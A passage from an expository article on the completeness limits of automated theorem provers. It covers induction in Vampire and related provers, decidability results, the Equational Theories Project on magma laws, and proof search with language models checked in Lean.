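The conjecture follows from the first two axioms. But r occurs in three axioms, u in two, and m and n in one each, so r is not the rarest symbol in any axiom, and SInE picks none. If SInE also accepts symbols up to one and a half times as common as the rarest, it picks u(x) → r(x), and then u(x). A fair prover with complete rules can therefore still miss r(c) in the first attempt, because it is listing the theorems of a smaller set of axioms.

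Any proof found with an incomplete strategy is still valid, since each step is sound. But if the prover runs out of inferences without finding a proof, the conjecture may still follow from the axioms. Vampire then reports that it found no refutation and that its strategy was incomplete. In practice, Vampire usually runs a series of different strategies for a short time each, so one strategy can find a proof that another misses.

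### How many problems remain unsolved

Provers compete every year in the CADE ATP System Competition, which sets a time limit for each problem and ranks systems mainly by how many problems they solve. A complete strategy may not find a proof within the limit, so an incomplete strategy that finds more proofs in that time is the better choice.

Bodingbauer, Hajdu and colleagues (2026) ran a recent version of Vampire with a single basic configuration on 17,603 TPTP problems, for roughly 5 to 10 seconds each. It found proofs for 7,757, or 44%. Some of the other 9,846 have no proof because their clauses are consistent. For the rest, the result doesn't show whether the prover needed more time, a different strategy or a clause that it had locked.

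Bodingbauer and colleagues also translated the proofs into Lean, which confirmed 7,081 of them, or 91%. Most of the failures came from Lean's 300-second limit and from steps that the translation doesn't yet handle.

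## What do provers with built-in induction miss?

A prover with a complete calculus still proves only what its axioms imply, and facts about all natural numbers, such as 0 + n = n, usually need induction axioms. For a formula φ(x), the induction axiom is "if φ(0), and if φ(x) implies φ(s(x)) for every x, then φ(x) for every x", where s(x) is the successor of x. People who verify software need such axioms constantly, because almost every program contains loops or recursion.

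Each formula φ has its own induction axiom. A fair enumerator could reach every theorem of Peano arithmetic by adding these axioms one at a time. But almost all of the axioms are irrelevant to a given problem, so a practical prover adds only a few and has to choose which formulas to use.

No program can list every truth of the standard model, so each designer chooses which truths to aim for. *Induction and Skolemization in saturation theorem proving* points out that this gives designers more freedom than they have in ordinary first-order proving.

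### Choosing the induction formula

Induction often fails when φ is the statement one wants to prove. Suppose the axioms are A(0), B(0), A(x) → B(s(x)) and B(x) → A(s(x)), and the goal is A(x) for every x. Induction on A(x) fails because A(x) yields only B(s(x)), not A(s(x)). Induction on "A(x) and B(x)" works immediately, although this statement is stronger than the goal.

Hetzl and Vierling write in *Unprovability results for clause set cycles* (2021) that finding a proof by induction essentially amounts to finding suitable induction formulas. These formulas may need more variables or more quantifiers than the goal has. For some families of quantifier-free goals, no fixed limit on the quantifiers in the induction formulas is enough.

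Vampire takes its induction formulas from the clauses it has derived. Suppose the axioms are x + 0 = x and x + s(y) = s(x + y), and the goal is x + (x + x) = (x + x) + x. The prover assumes that some number c is a counterexample, which gives the literal c + (c + c) ≠ (c + c) + c. It then negates this literal, replaces c with a variable and adds the induction axiom for the resulting formula.

The first version of this rule, which Giles Reger and Andrei Voronkov published in 2019, replaced c everywhere. The induction step then contains s(x) + (s(x) + s(x)), and the axioms give no way to move a successor out of the left side of a sum. A 2020 version can leave some occurrences of c in place, so it can use the formula c + (c + x) = (c + c) + x. For x = 0, both sides are c + c. Each time x goes up by one, both sides do too. The formula therefore holds for every x, including c, which contradicts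 the assumption. However, the prover has to choose among 63 formulas, because c occurs six times in the literal.

### From a prover to a structure

When a prover fails on a test problem, its rules may not allow a proof, or the proof may just be hard to find. In *The limits of automated inductive theorem provers*, Vierling reports that tests suggested the 2019 rule could not prove x + (x + x) = (x + x) + x, but he found a derivation using a variant of it. The derivation applies induction to x + x = x, which is false for every number except 0, solely to introduce a 0 into the clauses. A prover is unlikely to try this step, although the rules allow it.

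To show that a prover cannot prove some simple fact about numbers, Hetzl and Vierling, in *Arithmetical theories and the automation of induction*, first find a theory T that proves everything the prover can prove. Then they look for a structure in which the axioms of T are true and the fact is false. First-order rules preserve truth, so T cannot prove the fact, and neither can the prover. The argument does not depend on search order, time or memory, so a faster computer would make no difference.

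For most such provers, T could be Peano arithmetic, and the missed truth would be that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But users don't expect a program verifier to prove that. Hetzl and Vierling wanted examples of missed theorems that a user would notice, which requires a much weaker T.

For Vampire's literal rules, T consists of the original axioms and an induction axiom for every literal. Every step the prover takes is either an ordinary sound inference or the addition of one of these induction axioms. The literal may contain constants like c that the prover introduced earlier, so T allows its induction formulas to contain extra variables, called parameters, that can stand for any object.

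### Every number is even or odd

Let E(x) mean that x is even and O(x) that x is odd. The axioms are E(0), E(x) → O(s(x)), O(x) → E(s(x)), that 0 is not a successor, and that different numbers have different successors. The goal is "E(x) or O(x)" for every x. A single literal is a poor induction formula here:

| Induction formula | True of 0? | Does it pass from every x to s(x)? |
|---|---|---|
| E(x) | Yes | No, 0 is even and 1 is not |
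| O(x) | No | No, 1 is odd and 2 is not |
| ¬E(x) | No | No, 1 is not even and 2 is |
| ¬O(x) | Yes | No, 0 is not odd and 1 is |
| E(x) ∨ O(x) | Yes | Yes |

Induction on the last formula succeeds because E(x) gives O(s(x)) and O(x) gives E(s(x)). The induction step is a proof by cases, and it needs both cases.

The table doesn't rule out a proof that uses other literals, such as E(s(s(x))) or an equation, but Vierling's structure does. It contains the ordinary numbers and a second chain of objects, …, −1′, 0′, 1′, 2′, …, that is endless in both directions. Each object's successor is the next one in its chain. E is true of the ordinary even numbers and O of the ordinary odd numbers, and neither is true of any primed object. The axioms hold, since an implication such as E(x) → O(s(x)) is true whenever E(x) is false.

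Every induction axiom for a literal holds too. A literal about E or O that was true of 0 and passed from each x to s(x) would be true of all the ordinary numbers, which is impossible because E and O alternate there. For equations, a theorem that Jacques Herbrand proved in 1930 implies that induction holds in this structure. But 0′ is neither even nor odd, so the literal rule never proves the goal, although the prover can derive E(0), O(1), E(2) and every other particular case.

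Vierling found that clause splitting, as in AVATAR, doesn't strengthen the induction. His result doesn't cover provers that introduce new names for compound formulas. If a prover defined D(x) as "E(x) or O(x)", D(x) would be a single literal, and induction on it would succeed.

The converse fact, that no number is both even and odd, also causes trouble when one states it with addition as x + x + 1 ≠ y + y. Joseph Shoenfield showed in 1958 that, over basic axioms for successor, predecessor and addition, induction on all quantifier-free formulas adds only four facts:

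- Every number except 0 is the successor of its predecessor.
- x + y = y + x.
- x + (y + z) = (x + y) + z.
- If x + y = x + z, then y = z.

A structure made of pairs (i, q) satisfies all four. If i is 0, q is a natural number. If i is a positive integer, q can be any integer multiple of ½. Pairs add component by component, and the successor adds 1 to q. Then (1, 0) + (1, 0) + 1 and (1, ½) + (1, ½) are both (2, 1), so (2, 1) is both even and odd. A prover limited to induction on literals also misses the fact that no number is both even and odd.

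### Combining literals

In 2021 Vampire's developers described a rule that combines literals from several clauses into one induction formula. In the first example, a counterexample c gives ¬E(c) and ¬O(c). The rule uses these to form "E(x) or O(x)", and the prover finishes the proof almost immediately. Vierling analysed a version that can also use induction on two variables at once, going from x and y to s(x) and s(y). This version proves x + x + 1 ≠ y + y.

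This version still forms only disjunctions, so it fails on the axioms about A and B above, where the successful formula was "A(x) and B(x)". Vierling proved this using the ordinary numbers and the primed chain again. A and B are both true of every ordinary number, but A is true only of the even primed objects and B only of the odd ones. All four axioms hold. A disjunction that contains A(x), B(x) or one of their negations is true of at least every second primed object. If it also passes from each x to s(x), it is true of the ones in between, so induction on it holds even though A is false of 1′.

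Induction in steps of two solves this problem, because A(0) is an axiom, A(1) follows from B(0), and A(x) implies A(s(s(x))). Vierling then replaced the last two axioms with "if A(x) and B(x), then A(s(x)) and B(s(x))". In the new structure, the primed chain has stretches where only A is true and stretches where only B is true. These get longer further down the chain, so for any fixed step size, some are longer than the step. Going down from any primed object in steps of that size eventually reaches a place where a given disjunction is true, and the induction step then makes it true of the starting object. Induction on disjunctions therefore holds for every step size, but A is still not true of everything. Induction on "A(x) and B(x)" again proves the goal immediately.

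### Cycles between sets of clauses

In 2013, Abdelkader Kersani and Nicolas Peltier built induction into a saturation prover without adding induction axioms. Their program looks for a set of derived clauses S(c) about the supposed counterexample c such that S(0) is contradictory and S(s(c)) implies S(c). If S were true of some number, that number could not be 0, so S would also be true of its predecessor, and so on down forever. Natural numbers cannot decrease forever, so the prover can stop and report a contradiction. Hetzl and Vierling call such a set a clause set cycle.

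Cycles can prove that every number is even or odd when the user states this with addition, as "for some y, x = y + y or x = y + y + 1". A counterexample c would satisfy two clauses, c ≠ y + y and c ≠ y + y + 1, for every y. The number 0 is not a counterexample, because 0 = 0 + 0. If s(c) is a counterexample, so is c, because c = y + y would give s(c) = y + y + 1, and c = y + y + 1 would give s(c) = s(y) + s(y). Hetzl and Vierling show that induction on quantifier-free formulas does not prove this version. Whether a method misses "every number is even or odd" therefore depends on how the user states it.

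They also translated cycles into a theory of arithmetic that proves exactly as much. Its induction formulas may begin with "there is a y such that", as in the example, but they have no parameters. The prover must also first prove the base case and the step outright, and it may then draw the conclusion only for c.

This theory misses the fact that if x + 0 = x + x, then x = 0. Its axioms are the basic ones for successor, predecessor and addition, together with x + y = y + x and x + (y + z) = (x + y) + z. These axioms also hold in a structure with an extra object e, different from 0, for which e + e = e. Since e + 0 is also e, the fact fails for e.

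Vierling's dissertation strengthens the result by allowing full induction axioms with any conclusion, still without parameters. If a permitted formula is true of 0, and is true of s(x) whenever it is true of x, then it is true of every ordinary number. He shows that it is also true of extra objects arbitrarily far down each chain, so the induction step makes it true of all the others. This argument fails with parameters. For example, the formula "if x + 0 = e + x, then e = 0", with e as a parameter, is true of every ordinary number but false of e.

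The proof also needs only a parameter, y. With y fixed, we prove "if x + 0 = y + x, then y = 0" by induction on x. For x = 0, the condition is 0 + 0 = y + 0, so y = 0. For the step, s(x) + 0 = y + s(x) means s(x) = s(y + x), so x = y + x, and the induction hypothesis gives y = 0. Substituting x for y then gives the original fact.

Cycles can prove this more general statement if the user asks for it. The prover then has two constants, c for x and d for y, and the clauses c + 0 = d + c and d ≠ 0 form a cycle together with the axioms. The second constant replaces the parameter. So the method proves the general statement but misses a special case of it. Vierling found the same pattern in a variant of Vampire's 2019 rule combined with resolution. From R(0, y) and R(x, y) → R(s(x), y), this system proves R(x, y) for all x and y, but it can't prove R(x, x).

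Vierling also studied an induction method from 2017 in the prover Zipperposition, and neither it nor cycles is stronger in every case. For example, the axioms D(0, 0) and D(x, y) → D(s(x), s(s(y))) describe a relation D that links each number to its double. The Zipperposition method cannot prove from these axioms that every x has some y with D(x, y), but cycles prove it immediately. The difference disappears if the axioms also include a suitable definition of subtraction, because induction on "for all" formulas is then as strong as induction on "there is" formulas.

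### Guessing lemmas first

Some programs guess useful lemmas before they attempt the goal. They generate many candidate statements, test them on examples, use induction to prove those that pass, and add the proven ones to the axioms. Vierling considered an ideal program of this kind that finds every true equation about successor, predecessor and addition. First-order reasoning from these equations and the basic axioms still doesn't prove that no number is its own successor. This is because the equations all remain true in the structure from the first section, which has one extra object that is its own successor, if adding anything to that object gives the same object.

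Programs that look for Horn clauses do better, since x ≠ s(x) is a Horn clause, but they still miss some disjunctions. Let h(x) be half of x, rounded down. The axioms that define h and the other basic axioms are all Horn clauses. Even with every true Horn clause of this language added, these axioms do not imply "x = h(x) + h(x) or x = h(x) + h(x) + 1". If Horn clauses imply that one of two equations holds, they must imply one of the equations by itself, and neither of these equations is true of every number.

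### Missed truths that arithmetic can prove

Peano arithmetic proves every fact in this section that a prover missed, most of them by a single induction that fits in a few lines. Allowing induction on richer formulas can close all of these gaps, whereas adding axioms never eliminates Gödel sentences for good. Each richer set of formulas tends to leave another gap, as the move from literals to disjunctions did, until a fair prover allows induction on every formula.

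Combining literals makes the search larger. Suppose a prover has derived 20 literals about c. A rule that uses them one at a time has 20 formulas to try, if it replaces c everywhere, while a rule that can join any selection of them with "or" has 1,048,575. Each formula it tries also adds new clauses, which may supply more literals to combine. Vierling suggests a rule that joins whole clauses, which would handle both examples about A and B, but he expects the larger search to make it hard to implement efficiently. Clause set cycles avoid most of this extra search, because a cycle ends the search without adding clauses.

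## What completeness can a designer promise?

How much a designer can promise depends on the question the prover has to answer. If one program can list every statement for which the answer is yes, and another can list every statement for which it is no, a designer can run them in alternation and promise a decision procedure, which always stops with the right answer. If only the first program exists, the prover will eventually confirm every yes but may run forever when the answer is no.

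| Question about a statement | Can a program list every yes? | Can a program list every no? |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a tautology of propositional logic? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it true of the whole numbers with addition but no multiplication? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it follow from given first-order axioms? | Yes | Not in general |
| Is it true in every finite structure? | No | Yes |
| Is it valid in second-order logic? | No | No |
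| Is it true of the whole numbers with addition and multiplication? | No | No |

A truth table settles any statement of propositional logic. For the whole numbers with addition, Presburger's method removes the quantifiers one at a time. "Some whole number lies strictly between a and b" becomes a + 1 < b, and "Some y satisfies x = y + y" becomes "2 divides x". Once every quantifier is gone, only a calculation with particular numbers remains. A designer can therefore promise an answer to every statement in this theory, but not always a quick one. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that every method for deciding the theory needs time of at least 2^(2^(cn)), for some fixed c above 0, on some statements of length n.

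For first-order consequence, Gödel's completeness theorem supplies the list of yes answers, and Church's and Turing's results rule out a list of no answers.

### Truth in every finite structure

Someone who checks a database query may care only about finite structures, because every database is finite. But Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can list exactly the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure.

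The proof turns each program M that takes no input into a first-order sentence φ that describes a halting run of M. In a structure that satisfies φ, the objects, taken in order, serve as both moments of time and memory cells. The sentence φ states that M begins in its starting state with every cell blank, that each moment follows from the one before according to M's instructions, and that M halts at some moment. If M halts after n steps, a structure with n + 1 objects satisfies φ, because M can't reach more than n + 1 cells in n steps. Conversely, any finite structure that satisfies φ is a record of a halting run of M.

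So M never halts exactly when ¬φ is true in every finite structure. A program that listed every sentence true in all finite structures would therefore let us list every program that never halts, which the argument about the program D showed is impossible.

An ordinary first-order prover doesn't fill this gap. For some programs M that never halt, φ is true in an infinite structure that has extra moments after all the ordinary ones, where M halts at one of the extra moments. So ¬φ is not valid, and a sound prover will never derive it.

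A program can list every sentence that is false in some finite structure by checking the structures with one object, then two, and so on. But no program can calculate from any given sentence how large a structure it must check before concluding that the sentence is true in all finite structures. With that bound, it could also list all the sentences that are true in every finite structure, which no program can do.

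### Second-order logic

Second-order logic can quantify over sets of objects, so it can state induction as a single axiom: every set that contains 0 and the successor of each of its members contains every object. The induction axioms of first-order Peano arithmetic cover only the sets that some formula describes.

The single axiom excludes objects that we can't reach from 0 by taking successors. If a structure had such an object, the objects we can reach would form a set that contains 0 and the successor of each of its members but not every object in the structure, which the axiom rules out. Richard Dedekind showed in 1888 that induction in this form, together with the basic axioms about successors, is true only in the standard model and exact copies of it.

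Let P be all these axioms and the usual ones for addition and multiplication, joined by "and". An arithmetical sentence A is true in the standard model exactly when P → A is valid in second-order logic. A program that listed the valid formulas would therefore let us list all the truths of arithmetic, which Gödel showed is impossible. A program that listed the formulas that are not valid would also let us list these truths, because A is true exactly when P → ¬A is not valid.

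Designers of provers for such logics can still promise a weaker form of completeness. Leon Henkin proved in 1950 that the usual rules are complete if "every set" may mean every set in a sufficiently rich collection that the structure supplies. Under that reading, P no longer excludes stray objects.

### Running a prover beside a search for counterexamples

Users usually don't know in advance whether a conjecture follows from the axioms, so they often run a prover alongside a search for finite counterexamples. If the conjecture follows, a complete prover eventually finds a proof. If a finite counterexample exists, the search eventually finds one. If the only counterexamples are infinite, the search never succeeds, and the prover stops only if it happens to run out of new inferences.

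A third program that looks for infinite counterexamples can help, but for any combination of correct programs, all of them will still run forever on some conjectures. A combination that always stopped with an answer would decide first-order consequence, which no program can do.

### The Equational Theories Project

Terence Tao proposed in September 2024 to settle millions of such questions about magmas. A magma is a set with an operation ◇ that combines any two members into a member. A law is an equation that holds for all members, such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x. There are 4,694 different laws that use the operation at most four times, which makes 22,028,942 questions of the form "does every magma that satisfies this law also satisfy that one?" *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants had answered all of them by 14 April 2025, with proofs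 checked in Lean.

It is sometimes easy to tell whether one law implies another. The law x ◇ y = u ◇ w means that the operation always gives the same result, so it implies x ◇ y = y ◇ x. But x ◇ y = y ◇ x doesn't imply x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z, because taking the average of two numbers satisfies only the first law.

Garrett Birkhoff proved a completeness theorem for equational laws. One law implies another exactly when a finite number of replacements, each allowed by the first law, turns one side of the second into the other. *Rózsa* (2026), a paper on certified equational reasoning, gives an example in which three replacements using x ◇ y = x turn ((x ◇ y) ◇ z) ◇ w into x. A program can therefore list all the true implications, but no general method can decide which implications are true.

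| Answer | Number of implications |
|---|---|
| True | 8,173,585 |
| False, with a finite counterexample | 13,854,537 |
| False, with only infinite counterexamples | 820 |

The participants refuted most of the false implications by brute force. They tried all of the roughly 4.3 billion magmas with up to four members, and 524 of those magmas were enough to refute 13.6 million implications. There are about 3 × 10¹⁷ magmas with five members, too many to check one by one.

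Participants also used provers. Janota (2025) tested one of them, Vampire, on its own in *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project*. He ran it on each of the 22 million questions separately, alternating between its proof search and its search for finite counterexamples, with time limits of up to ten minutes. Vampire proved every true implication and refuted all but 1,062 of the false ones.

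### An implication that fails only in infinite magmas

Law 1117 of the project is x = y ◇ ((y ◇ (x ◇ z)) ◇ z), and law 2441 is x = (x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ x)) ◇ x. Bolan and colleagues explain why no finite magma can separate them.

Let L(u) = y ◇ u and R(u) = u ◇ z. Law 1117 means that applying R, L, R and L in that order to any x gives x back. R therefore never gives the same result for two different members, since the remaining steps would then give the same result for both. On a finite set, such a function reaches every member, so any member u is R(x) for some x. Applying L, R, L and R to u is the same as applying R, L, R, L and R to x. The first four steps give x back, and the last gives R(x), which is u. With y and z both equal to u, this is law 2441.

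On an infinite set, R can miss some members. An example is the integers with x ◇ y defined as 2x minus y/2, where y/2 is rounded down. Law 1117 holds, but Law 2441 fails. For x = 1, we get 1 ◇ 1 = 2, then 2 ◇ 1 = 4, then 1 ◇ 4 = 0, and then 0 ◇ 1 = 0, whereas the law holds only if the result is 1.

To prove implications that hold only in finite magmas, the participants gave Vampire extra axioms, such as that certain functions reach every member if they never send two members to the same place. This produced about 200 proofs. Other cases needed further facts about functions on finite sets, and Bolan and colleagues note that nothing like Birkhoff's theorem is available for the finite version of the question.

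One finite question and its mirror image stayed open after the rest of the Equational Theories Project was complete. The question was whether law 677, x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y)), implies law 255, x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x, in every finite magma. In December 2026 the mathematician David Roberts announced in *Finite-case Equational Theories Project complete!*, on his blog theHigherGeometer, that finite counterexamples now exist, so the implication fails.

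### When the prover stops without a proof

A complete prover that runs out of inferences has shown that the conjecture doesn't follow, but it usually doesn't produce a counterexample. Janota, Rawson and Schulz (2026), in *Case Study*, showed how to build one for questions like these.

For example, x = y(x(y(yy))) doesn't imply x = (xx)(x(xx)) (we omit the sign ◇). To refute the implication, Vampire assumes that a is different from (aa)(a(aa)), and can infer nothing further. To get a magma, we take all the expressions that can be built from a and repeatedly replace any part of the form y(x(y(yy))) with x. Each replacement makes the expression shorter, so the process ends. Since Vampire found nothing to infer, the order of the replacements doesn't matter, and each expression has one final form. These final forms are the members of the magma. The law x = y(x(y(yy))) holds because the replacements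 enforce it. The expression (aa)(a(aa)) has no part to replace, so it is a different member from a, and the law x = (xx)(x(xx)) fails.

Janota and colleagues counted 13,854,015 implications that Vampire had refuted with finite counterexamples, and 817 more that it had refuted by running out of new inferences to make. With more time, the search for finite counterexamples found them for 513 of the 817, leaving 304. Independent tools checked the infinite magmas for 261 of those 304.

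That leaves 525 false implications that Vampire did not refute. Since 820 false implications have only infinite counterexamples and Vampire refuted at most 304 of them, at least 516 of the 525 must be of this kind. A search for finite counterexamples could never have refuted these.

The proportion varies with the subject. A similar study, *Implication semilattice of 990 quadratic quasigroup equational laws* (2026), covers magmas in which every equation a ◇ x = b or x ◇ a = b has exactly one solution. In that study, software found a finite counterexample to every false implication.

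Laws with five operations are harder. Some of them, called Austin laws, hold in infinite magmas but in no finite magma with more than one member. In *Trace-Tree Magmas*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for infinite counterexamples among operations on trees. Such an operation normally joins its two arguments into a larger tree, and a few rules specify exceptions. Their program showed that 28 of 96 candidate laws are Austin laws, with proofs that Lean accepted. Vampire and two other provers, E and Twee, gave no answer on any of the 28 within two minutes each. Zhao and colleagues point out that their program's failure on the other 68 is no evidence that those laws lack infinite magmas.

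### What a timeout tells the user

A prover that runs out of time may only need different options. Bolan and colleagues describe a theorem about a much longer law. Prover9 first took several hours to prove it, but only 0.2 seconds with better options. Vampire found no proof until its developers suggested other options, and then it took three seconds.

A search for finite counterexamples still provides information if it stops early, because it has ruled out every size it finished. Law 1518 does not imply law 47, and the smallest counterexample has 15 members. A search with the program Mace4 ruled out magmas with 10 members in two and a half minutes but could not finish size 11 in seven hours. The participants then added some consequences of law 1518, including a few that hold only in finite magmas, and the program finished size 11 in under a second and size 14 in half an hour. The first attempt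 alone had established that no counterexample has 10 or fewer members.

Experience with similar questions can also make a timeout informative. In Janota's experiment, all 1,062 implications that Vampire left open after ten minutes were false. This was known only because the project had already settled every implication by other means, and it doesn't guarantee the same result for harder laws. Participants also used timeouts to guide their search for counterexamples. If a prover ran for many minutes without showing that an implication held under some convenient extra property, they looked for a counterexample with that property. One such search led to an infinite magma that refuted the implication.

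### How to word a claim of completeness

*Less Is More* (2026), a paper on language models' answers to questions about magmas, claims that finite model search is "complete for FALSE". The 820 implications in the table refute this, because they are false but have no finite counterexample. The search does find a counterexample whenever a finite one exists, so the claim would have been correct if limited to those cases.

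A careful completeness claim specifies the logic, the calculus, the strategy and the resources. For a resolution prover, it might read: "If a conjecture follows from the axioms in first-order logic, resolution with factoring can derive a contradiction from the axioms and the negated conjecture. With its fair strategy, which leaves out no axioms and discards only redundant clauses, this prover will find a contradiction, given unlimited time and memory." If the claim omits the logic, users may expect the prover to prove truths about the whole numbers that the axioms don't imply. If it omits the strategy, they may not know about choices such as AVATAR's locks, which can lose a proof that the calculus allows. If it omits the resources, they may think the guarantee applies to a one-minute run.

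Even a perfect prover works only on the problem as the user entered it. Participants in the project obtained several false "proofs" that law 677 implies law 255 in finite magmas because they had misplaced a quantifier in Prover9's input.

### Provers built on language models

Since about 2020, developers have used language models (programs trained to continue text) to write formal proofs. A model proposes steps or a whole proof, a checker such as Lean accepts or rejects them, and the model tries again after a rejection. These systems don't work through derivations in order, and nobody can promise that one will find a particular proof.

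A designer could easily guarantee completeness by letting the model and a fair enumerator take turns. The combination would eventually prove every theorem and would run at no less than half the model's speed. The guarantee would matter very little in practice, because the enumerator would reach only very short proofs in any realistic time.

A search can prove only what its checker accepts. A program can go through all possible texts in order of length, give each one to Lean for a little longer on every pass, and print the statement whenever Lean accepts a proof. This program eventually lists every statement that has a proof Lean accepts, including everything a language model proves in Lean. Lean's logic includes arithmetic, so if it proves only truths, Gödel's theorem gives a true statement that no language model can prove in it, such as the statement that Lean's logic is consistent. Lean's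 three standard axioms also neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, if they are consistent with the usual stronger axioms of set theory. Excluded middle does follow from the three axioms, so a language model can argue by cases on any statement.

This limit applies even without a checker. If we ran a fixed model on every possible question with every possible sequence of random choices, the statements it output as true would also form a list. Either some of them would be false, or the list would miss a true statement of the form "D never halts".

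Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Solvers to Research* that when Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, but someone still has to check that the statement means what the mathematician intended.

Recent results show how much can be proved from the axioms. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal standard. In July 2026, an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939 and concerns when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that others had verified the result by the next morning. A program trying all polynomial maps in turn would also have reached the counterexample eventually, but Tao thought it highly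 unlikely that brute force would have found it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

Language models have also settled every small case of a problem that is undecidable in a more general form. In *Proving at Scale for Universal Algebra*, Araújo, Hůla and colleagues studied whether all the equations that hold in a finite algebra follow from finitely many of them. For 0 and 1 with addition modulo 2, the group axioms and x + x = 0 are enough. Ralph McKenzie proved in 1996 that no algorithm answers this question for every finite algebra, and nobody knows whether one exists for semigroups, the algebras in which x(yz) = (xy)z. Language-model agents answered it for all 17,282 semigroups with up to six members and wrote the proofs in Lean. Only four have no finite set of equations that implies the rest. People chose the targets and sent about 1,100 prompts over three months.

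### Replacing proofs with convincing explanations

Assuming the system F is consistent, it is easy to explain informally why a Gödel sentence G is true, even though F doesn't prove it. Mathematicians also have convincing reasons to believe some statements they can't yet prove, such as that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. One might hope that every true statement has at least a convincing informal explanation.

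In *Explanation-Gödel and Plausibility-Gödel*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that some true sentences have no convincing explanation if a computer can check whether an explanation is convincing and only true sentences have convincing explanations. Let E be the program that checks explanations, and let S be a sentence that is true exactly when E accepts no explanation of S. If S were false, E would accept an explanation of it, which the second condition forbids. So S is true, and E accepts no explanation of it. Gödel's argument applies to these explanations as it does to proofs, because it requires only that a computer can check proofs and that proofs never establish falsehoods.

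Aaronson credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano with a variant that drops the second condition and uses plausibility arguments, which may support false statements. S could then be false, meaning that a plausibility argument exists for a sentence stating that none exists. This is odd, since the argument's existence refutes its conclusion, but it isn't a contradiction. Aaronson thinks that some useful system of this kind may exist, though not one with every property we might want. A checker that accepts everything would give every truth a plausibility argument, as the mathematician Joshua Zelinsky noted in a comment on the post, so any useful version needs further requirements.

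Zelinsky also gave an example of a plausible argument that fails. Leonhard Euler showed in the eighteenth century that x³ + y³ = z³ has no solutions in positive whole numbers, but by a rough count there should be infinitely many. There are about N³ ways to choose x, y and z up to N, and x³ + y³ − z³ takes values up to about N³ in size. If those values behaved like random numbers, each doubling of N would add roughly the same expected number of solutions.
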